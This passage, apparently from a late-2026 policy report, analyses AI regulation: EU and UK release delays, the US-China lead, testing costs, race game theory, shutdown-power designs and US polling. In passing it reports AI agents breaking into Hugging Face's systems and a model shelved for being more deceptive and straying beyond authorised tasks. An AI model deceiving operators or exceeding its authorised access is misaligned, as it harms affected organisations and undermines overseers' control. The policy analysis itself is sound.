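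Governments have some control over the strongest open models because these models are so large. A model with 2 trillion parameters, such as the largest Chinese ones, needs about a terabyte of memory even at half a byte per parameter, far more than a personal computer has. So most people who want to run the full model will rent servers, which a cloud provider can shut down. Licensed chips could eventually help stop some of the remaining copies. Neither method would do much to stop smaller models that run on a laptop, and these are becoming more capable too.

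Once people have downloaded a model, a shutdown order can stop particular copies but can't take the model out of circulation. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading has to act before the developer publishes the weights, while one company still controls every copy.

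## Whether binding rules cost a country its lead or its access to AI

Trump fears that binding rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, and Jonathan Reynolds fears that a British law would cut Britain off from American models. Past releases offer little evidence for Reynolds's fear. Whether Trump is right depends on the kind of rule. A test before release shortens the American lead by a limited amount of time, while a rule that slows research shortens it further every year.

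### Late and missing releases in Europe

The best evidence on access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

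By this measure, 11% of releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK. That makes 68 cases, though a model apparently counts twice if it was late in both places. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory problems, especially through its limits on training models with personal data. There were more problems with models that handle images, audio or live video than with text-only models. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK.

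Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between 7% and 11% needs another explanation. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applies to language models. If that is right, part of the delay came from uncertainty, which a government can reduce without weakening the rule.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data cover just the first ten months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, when the Commission could not yet enforce them.

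### Whether Britain should expect to lose access

Smith, who opposes the British government's clause on AI suppliers, cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation already delays British access to frontier models. The figure does show that some models came late, but it gives minor variants the same weight as flagships. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build applications on the model from the same day as Americans.

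Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every model the four companies released to the American public reached the EU and the UK on time.

Reynolds could answer that none of this tests his prediction, because Britain has never required companies to have their models tested before release. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by skipping it. Both points are fair, and they are reasons for Britain to copy a duty that developers already have elsewhere. A company that has evaluated a model for the AI Act could give the British regulator much the same results and would save little by staying away, whereas a test required only in Britain would be more likely to keep it away.

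Leaving the law unchanged does not secure access either. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Britain had no AI law for the companies to object to, and ministers kept AISI's access only through diplomacy. British law also played no part in the loss of Fable in June. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

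In Markeviciute (2026), *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, study co-author John Lidiard says he wants policymakers to be "calibrated to the risk" of delays and to consider them when they design AI rules. The figures support that. A British testing duty might well delay some models, and ministers should count this as a drawback, but the record gives them little reason to expect Britain to lose the best models altogether.

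Ministers should also consider the harm of having no duty. A hospital gains little from early access to a model it is afraid to use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust.

### How large the American lead is

How much a delay hurts the leading country depends on how far ahead it is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best Chinese open-weight model. On 3 December the Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level at the start of September.

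The gap depends on when models are released. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and by Raschka's method the gap on that date was 52 days. A fair summary for the autumn of 2026 is two to three months.

The lag is larger when averaged over a longer period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The two averages cover different sets of models, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

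The trend is disputed. The Decoder reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation sees the gap widening, while the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That sounds much smaller but doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a few points on a test can take months to gain. All these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can use, and the leading companies may have better ones they have not released.

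The American lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity, and from that the number of chips it could hold. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

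Chip production supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's chips will provide roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, smuggling would not close the gap, because even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

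The United States is a few months ahead of China in models and years ahead in hardware. Its hardware lead lets American companies run more experiments to recover lost time. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best public models with far fewer chips, so that lead may not make up for every delay.

### What testing costs in money and time

Official estimates of compliance costs are modest, though they mostly concern AI other than general-purpose models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to at most about 8.5% of the system's price. These estimates don't cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later during the negotiations.

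Testing a frontier model costs far more in absolute terms but much less as a share of revenue. If a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion employed 100 specialists to test its models, at a generous $1 million each per year including their computing costs, it would spend $100 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. A start-up could not afford that, which is one reason most of these laws exempt small developers.

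Delay is the more serious drawback. Trump's voluntary review lasts up to 30 days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but sometimes only days with later models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Thirty days might therefore be too short to test an unfamiliar model thoroughly.

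If Congress required a 30-day test that developers could not run alongside their own launch preparations, every American model would reach the public 30 days later, and Raschka's 93-day gap would shrink to 63 days. The gap would not shrink by another 30 days with each new model, because developers could work on the next model while testers examined the last. The companies' lead in unreleased models would hardly change. Chinese developers might also lose some time, since they cannot train on a model's answers until it is on sale.

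By contrast, a rule that slowed American research progress by 10% and had no effect on China would set the United States back about 36 days every year, using up a 93-day lead in two and a half years. A cap on models that improve their successors could set it back much further, and a six-month test would erase the whole public lead at once. The administration therefore has a good argument against some binding rules, but a weak one against a month of testing.

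A rule also sets a country back only by the delay it adds to what companies would do anyway. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a new top model. No law required OpenAI to test the model or withhold it. A legal duty to test would have added little delay here, but would matter more for a developer that preferred not to test.

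OpenAI did fall behind a Chinese company for a few weeks on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it appeared on 23 October, while GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have replaced, had 53. The United States kept first place because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. A compulsory test would apply to every American developer, so the country could not rely in the same way on one company to keep the lead when another fell behind. But no American company would lose customers to a domestic rival merely for being careful.

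### The race as a game between two countries

A government may accept all these figures and still refuse to slow down, because its best choice depends on what the other country does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show which beliefs would lead a government to refuse.

Suppose countries A and B each choose either to race, developing AI as fast as they can, or to restrain themselves enough to make it safe. Leading in AI is worth 10 points and trailing is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 6 on average. Both countries would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. If both restrain themselves, there is no catastrophe.

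In the first case, governments think the danger is small. They put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if one country races and 3% if both do. A country that races alone expects 8 points (10 minus 2% of 100), while the other expects 0 (2 minus 2). If both race, each expects 3 (6 minus 3). Each cell below lists A's points first.

| Risk of 2% or 3% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
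| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is best for A whatever B does, since A gets 8 points instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3 points each, although both would have got 6 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the claim that a country can't risk slowing down is based on it.

Now suppose both governments think the risks are three times as high, at 6% if one country races and 9% if both do, and nothing else changes.

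| Risk of 6% or 9% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B restrains itself, A now gets 6 points by doing the same and only 4 by racing. If B races, A is still slightly better off racing, with −3 instead of −4. Each country does best by matching the other. The two governments would both hold back if they trusted each other, but without that trust they would both race, even though both would be better off holding back.

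### Which beliefs change the choice

With these numbers, racing alone stops being worthwhile once it creates a risk above 4%, because the gain from a certain lead is only 4 points. If the second racer also adds more than four percentage points of risk, restraint is best even when the other country races. Whatever China does, then, someone who thinks advanced AI is very likely to escape control should want to stop, and someone who thinks the chance is negligible should want to race. China's behaviour should change the choice only for people between these views. Much of the public disagreement about China may therefore be about how dangerous AI is.

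Trust matters a great deal for governments in the middle. In the second table, A does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will hold back too. Inspections or other evidence of what B is doing could raise A's estimate above that level. In the first table, A would rather race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

Verification can still help in the first table if it lets each country detect cheating quickly and respond to it. Neither country can then expect to race alone for long, so the choice is between racing together for 3 points and holding back together for 6. This requires an agreement that both sides can enforce, which is much harder to get than reassurance. Whether states can make such promises credible is a separate problem.

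The tables also wrongly treat the two countries as equals. If A is ahead and has an 80% chance of leading whenever both make the same choice, mutual restraint is worth 8.4 points to A and 3.6 to B. A has little to gain by cheating, since leading for certain is worth only 1.6 points more. But if racing alone was enough to put B in front, B could gain 6.4 points, and racing would still leave it slightly better off at a 6% risk.

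This fits the suspicion in Beijing that a freeze would keep China in second place. It also suggests that the United States, as the leader, should want a mutual limit more than China does, and may have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits. The same numbers show why Washington fears slowing down alone, since a leader that holds back while its rival races has more to lose.

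### How much of a lead to spend on safety

Most of the rules under debate would have a country use part of its lead to make its systems safer, without forcing it to choose between racing and stopping. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this trade-off between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

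When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is more careful than that, the second team benefits from cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. The units are abstract, so these percentages are not forecasts.

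The model partly supports the Trump administration's position, because a larger lead allows more safety. But a leader that won't give up any of its lead to take precautions is no safer than one with no lead. Risk also rises if both sides believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, since that is what high enmity means in the model.

Armstrong and his co-authors found, surprisingly, that the danger in their model rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that cutting safety a little could put it in front. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so this result is not evidence against verifying one. It does suggest that inspectors should check whether a rival is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how advanced its AI is.

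Two of the model's assumptions fit the present race badly. The first is that there is a single winner, whereas Chinese developers have kept matching American models a few months later. The second is that only the winner's safety matters, but the agents that entered Hugging Face did damage although no one had won the race.

In the model, additional teams can also increase the danger, and several of the teams in the real race are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another at least as closely as with Moonshot or DeepSeek. A binding American rule could stop them from cutting back on safety to get ahead of each other, and Washington does not need China's agreement to impose one.

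## Who should hold the power to stop an AI system

People who accept that an AI system may need to be stopped can still distrust the official who would give the order. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic added to that distrust. Lawmakers could instead leave the power with the developer, require officials to get a judge's approval first, or give the power to a new independent agency.

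### When, what and who

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear when a shutdown is justified, what it would shut off, or who would order it. Their article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, appeared in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

The proposals disagree about when to act, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably have called the break-in a loss of control, unless the exception for structured tests applied. California's advisers want the state to step in when a company refuses to contain its system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), but OpenAI eventually acted on its own. A draft bill from Anthropic requires a threat of mass casualties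 or more than $1 billion in damage, which the break-in does not seem to have posed.

But these are rival proposals, and a legislature can choose one trigger. It can list events that investigators can verify, such as a model entering another organisation's computers or blocking an instruction to stop. It would still need a general clause for unforeseen dangers, and that clause will be vague, as in most emergency laws.

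What to shut off matters just as much. An order against GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, might have cut off paying customers, even though ending OpenAI's own tests was enough. A law can address this by requiring the official to choose the narrowest measure likely to work and name it in the order.

The risk is that several officials hold shutdown power at the same time. California might order a shutdown while federal agencies were using the same model to defend their networks, and Congress would have to decide whose order prevails. But rejecting every bill would not remove the power, as the June order showed. Klaassen and Frazier's concerns justify drafting a shutdown law carefully, but they are weak reasons to reject one altogether.

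### Misuse, dependence and free speech

*'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) objects to the sweeping power the House bill would give the government. The fear that officials would use this power against companies they dislike is reasonable. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. In September, Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported that a court had struck down the blacklisting. The case suggests that officials may abuse a legal power and that a court can correct them.

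Threats are harder to correct because an official who hints at a shutdown may get what he wants without issuing an order that a judge could review. A law could require officials to put any request to withhold a model in writing and report it to Congress within days. Some officials would still drop hints off the record, but a company could at least cite the law when it refused.

A mistaken order to stop a model could harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity. Hospitals need a fallback anyway, since a model can fail or its developer can withdraw it. Officials could also leave a restricted version running for essential users. Requiring the government to compensate customers for orders it could not justify would make officials take those losses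 seriously, but the prospect of a large bill might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster. A commentary in CyberScoop compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. In 1994 researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit the same access. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could likewise take AI systems offline. This is a strong argument against chips that a regulator can disable remotely, but a weaker one against the House bill, because a developer can already turn off its own servers and its staff can check that an order is genuine before they obey it.

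Free speech is a separate problem from retaliation. Users and developers can argue that a model's answers are speech, or help people to speak, so switching it off is like closing a newspaper. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court accepted the government's justification, which was based on China's access to Americans' data rather than the content of the videos. Courts would probably uphold an order to stop an AI agent from breaking into hospital computer systems on similar grounds. They should not uphold an order against a chatbot because its political answers annoyed a minister, and a shutdown law could expressly forbid such orders.

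### How likely a disaster must be

No official can be sure that a system is dangerous, so any power to stop one will sometimes lead to mistakes. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a system will cause a disaster unless someone stops it. Shutting down a harmless system costs F. Failing to shut down a dangerous one costs M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × F, because the shutdown is wasted only if the system was harmless, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × M. Acting is therefore justified when

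*p* > F/(F + M).

This assumes that the shutdown works and that stopping a truly dangerous system has no significant cost of its own.

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion loses about $411 million in sales if its models are offline for three days. Adding its customers' losses might bring F to $1 billion. Suspending one account might cost $10 million, while an order that also halted hospitals and banks might cost $10 billion. The table gives the probability above which each measure is worth taking.

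| Cost of the disaster (M) | Suspend one account (F = $10 million) | Shut down the models for three days (F = $1 billion) | Also halt hospitals and banks (F = $10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

Only the ratio between the two costs matters. An official who thinks a $10 billion disaster is only 5% likely should suspend the account and leave the models running. The best argument for the milder measures in the House bill is that they let officials act on weaker evidence.

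If officials act whenever the chance of disaster reaches 1%, and it is usually about that high, roughly 99 of every 100 orders will turn out to be unnecessary, even though each was sensible. The public will see mostly false alarms and will find it hard to tell a careful official from a vindictive one by the results. A reviewing court should therefore judge an order by what the official knew at the time. It should also ask for evidence about M, the size of the possible disaster, because an official who can merely assert that it is enormous can justify almost any order.

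Whoever decides will also tend to count some costs more than others. Suppose a needless shutdown (F) costs $1 billion and a disaster (M) costs $10 billion, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster. Both outcomes would then cost the developer $1 billion, so it would wait until the probability of disaster reached 50%, while the public would want it to act at 9%. An official who expected blame for a disaster but hardly any for a needless shutdown would act when the probability was still too low to justify it.

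### When waiting for a judge costs more than a mistake

Suppose an AI system might be dangerous, and if it is, it will do $1 billion of damage a day. A hearing takes three days, and we generously assume that the judge always decides correctly. An official can wait for the hearing or shut the system down at once and let the judge restore it afterwards. A needless three-day shutdown costs $1 billion.

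If the official thinks the danger is 40% likely, acting first has an expected cost of $0.6 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for waiting. Acting first is therefore cheaper, even though the official will be wrong more often than right. At 10%, waiting is cheaper, with an expected cost of $0.3 billion compared with $0.9 billion for acting first. The break-even point is 25%, calculated with the same formula but with M replaced by the $3 billion of damage done before the hearing.

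The case for acting first is stronger when an agent does damage faster. If the damage doubles each day, from $1 billion to $2 billion to $4 billion, the break-even point falls to 12.5%. A faster court leaves the break-even point at 25%, because it shortens a needless shutdown as much as it shortens the wait. But it greatly reduces the cost of either mistake. If a judge can rule within six hours, waiting costs at most $0.25 billion and a needless shutdown costs about $0.08 billion.

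Slow review after an order is costly too. The June order lasted 18 days. At $1 billion for every three days, a needless shutdown of that length would cost $6 billion. An official facing a possible $10 billion disaster should then require a 37.5% probability of disaster before ordering a shutdown, instead of the 9% that would justify a three-day one. A company's right to a quick hearing therefore also helps the official, who can act sooner if a mistaken order would be reversed quickly.

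### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants a court to approve a shutdown in advance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed in June giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments, under rules that prevent overreach. The company then turned its proposals into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

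Under the leaked bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

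The word "imminent" makes this test strict. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a material risk as soon as the public has it. But the harm may become imminent only when someone starts using it for that purpose, and the government may not know when that happens.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public (F in the calculation above). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model (M). His complaint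 slightly overstates the problem, since the government has to prove a large M before the judge weighs anything. But the draft does not require the judge to give a possible trillion-dollar disaster more weight than one that barely meets the threshold.

The evidence might also be poor. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Hashim notes that they could certify themselves. The developer could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A staff member of the testing organisation METR told California's Senate that auditors already feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. California's advisers suggested that the state should license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies,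 which would reduce that pressure.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts do with urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the comparison. He thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

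The two positions are closer than they sound, because requiring a judge's approval causes little delay if the judge can grant an order within hours. The remaining dispute is over how much proof the judge should require at the start. It is reasonable to require a detailed case that defeats the developer on every question before a permanent ban, but not in the first hours of an emergency.

Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's export controls in place. If so, the department could still send a letter like the one in June whenever it expected to lose in court. The draft would make the careful process slow but still allow the quick one that harmed Anthropic. He promised to revise the sections that override state law, and wanted states to keep a role in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models.

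### What other industries had

American law already uses all four designs for other dangers.

| Who decides | AI proposal | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Reactor operators who reach a limit in their licence |
| An official, with a court able to review the order later | AI Kill Switch Act | Aircraft groundings; mine evacuations |
| A court, in advance | Anthropic's draft bill | Workplace safety orders |
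| An independent agency | None of the bills above | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The closest political precedent is a bill that Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced in 2010. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency, after which an official could order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed them. Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off the country's internet during mass protests, and comparisons to that shutdown badly damaged the bill. The sponsors reintroduced it with a sentence barring officials from shutting down the internet, but it never passed.

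The sponsors of the 2010 bill had pointed out that a 1934 law already gave the president broad power over communications in wartime. By defeating the bill, opponents kept that older, vaguer power in place. Something similar could happen if Congress rejects every shutdown bill and leaves export controls as they are. The 2010 bill applied to infrastructure that the government would designate in advance, with known owners and locations. Officials cannot draw up such a list for AI agents that may move between rented servers.

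The power to ground aircraft is closer to a working shutdown power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately, and an airline or manufacturer can challenge it in court afterwards. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The FAA knew which aircraft were affected and had flight data suggesting a common cause. A grounded aircraft stays where it is, and airlines could use other planes.

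Even so, the FAA acted late. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash killed 157 people. Agreed measurements helped the FAA see the danger but did not make it act. AI regulators lack even those measurements. Nobody publishes how many hours agents run without incident, so a regulator cannot easily calculate whether one model is more dangerous than another.

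Nuclear power has the most precise limits. A reactor's licence sets conditions for safe operation, such as how much coolant may leak, and the operator must shut down or take other specified steps if the reactor no longer meets them. The operator makes that decision, but it agreed to the limits in advance, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at the plant. No comparable numerical limit exists for an AI model's tendency to deceive its operators or escape from a test.

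The commission can also act without such a number. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors did not restart until 1989. An AI agency could similarly act on evidence about a company's conduct, such as staff who ignore alerts, while the science of testing models is still immature. It would need inspectors inside the companies and a way to decide when a company had improved enough to resume.

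Independence would be harder to guarantee. President Trump dismissed one of the nuclear regulator's five commissioners in June 2025, long before his term was due to end. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill that, according to LawAI, would have the government's AI standards centre run a system of independent evaluators. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

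Workplace law offers a compromise between acting quickly and requiring a judge's approval. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close it, so the government must ask a federal court for an order. The judge can grant a temporary one for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. In mines, by contrast, federal inspectors can order people out immediately. The danger in both cases is often easy to recognize, such as a trench with no supports or a build-up of gas. A judge would usually need an expert to explain an AI model's test results.

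A court could approve AI shutdown orders in advance if a judge with technical advisers were available at any hour. Until such a judge is available, an official should be able to order a narrow shutdown that lapses after three days unless a judge extends it. The developer would still have to act first. In the example above, a needless order would cost about $1 billion instead of the $6 billion for an 18-day shutdown, and the government would have to show its evidence within days. An independent agency would be better suited to slower decisions, such as whether a company's precautions are good enough to release its next model.

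## How official positions shape the domestic debate

Congress could adopt any of these designs but has passed none, although most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter AI rules. Trump's opposition to binding rules has not persuaded most voters, and it has divided his party and given states a reason to legislate on their own. It is harder to establish how much of this he caused, because public worry about AI, state laws and splits in both parties all existed before his remarks of September 2026.

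### What the polls measured

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting on the day Trump dismissed the companies' warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

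In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Neither answer was to slow down. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

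A conditional pause is more popular. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that over two-thirds of voters agreed with the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. Politicians could therefore cite either a third or two-thirds of the public as wanting to stop, depending on which poll they choose.

The polls agree more on whether there should be rules at all. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Voters also seem unconvinced by Trump's main argument. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation in April, even when told that the United States might lose its lead. Giving that answer in a survey requires no sacrifice,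 and voters might feel differently if a Chinese company actually moved ahead.

People agree much less on who should write the rules. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. People also worry about more than losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. Some people in the larger group might care more about fraud or weapons than about a kill switch.

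### Whether voters follow their leaders

People often adopt the positions of their party's leader, but most Republicans don't seem to have done so on AI risk. Trump says the warnings concern things that won't happen, yet 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while only 28% thought Trump did. Of these Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% were unsure about his handling of AI, so he may still be able to win them over.

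The parties differ more over what to do about AI than over how worried they are. Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold that view. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found equal concern in both parties but very different levels of trust in the government to regulate AI. Leaders may therefore influence which policies people support more than how worried they are. But Republicans were suspicious of regulation long before Trump, and that alone could explain the gap.

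*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Green Party supporters in Germany were more in favor than others of limiting what AI systems produce. The study attributes this partly to signals from party leaders, but people may also choose a party that already agrees with them, and surveys taken at a single time cannot separate these explanations. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered seven countries, political ideology made no difference to support for regulating AI.

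Experiments can test whether political messages change opinions, because researchers decide at random who hears which message. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement reduced that share by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. The messages changed opinions, but the effects were too small to turn a large majority into a minority.

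The experiment also tested whether people would act on their opinions by signing a petition. About 45% of the control group were willing to sign, and hearing an optimistic or balanced statement reduced that share by about 3 points. Only around 3% of all participants actually signed. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on AI, since talking about it does not seem to mobilise supporters.

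The experiment is limited as evidence about Trump because its politician was fictitious and had no loyal voters, and the statements concerned jobs, not systems that escape control. A closer test would show a random half of a group of Republicans what Trump said in Doonbeg and compare their views with the other half's. Trump's influence might also depend on what else Republicans heard. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments on other issues in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had shaped its position. Critics who point to the technology investors around Trump may be weakening his influence in this way.

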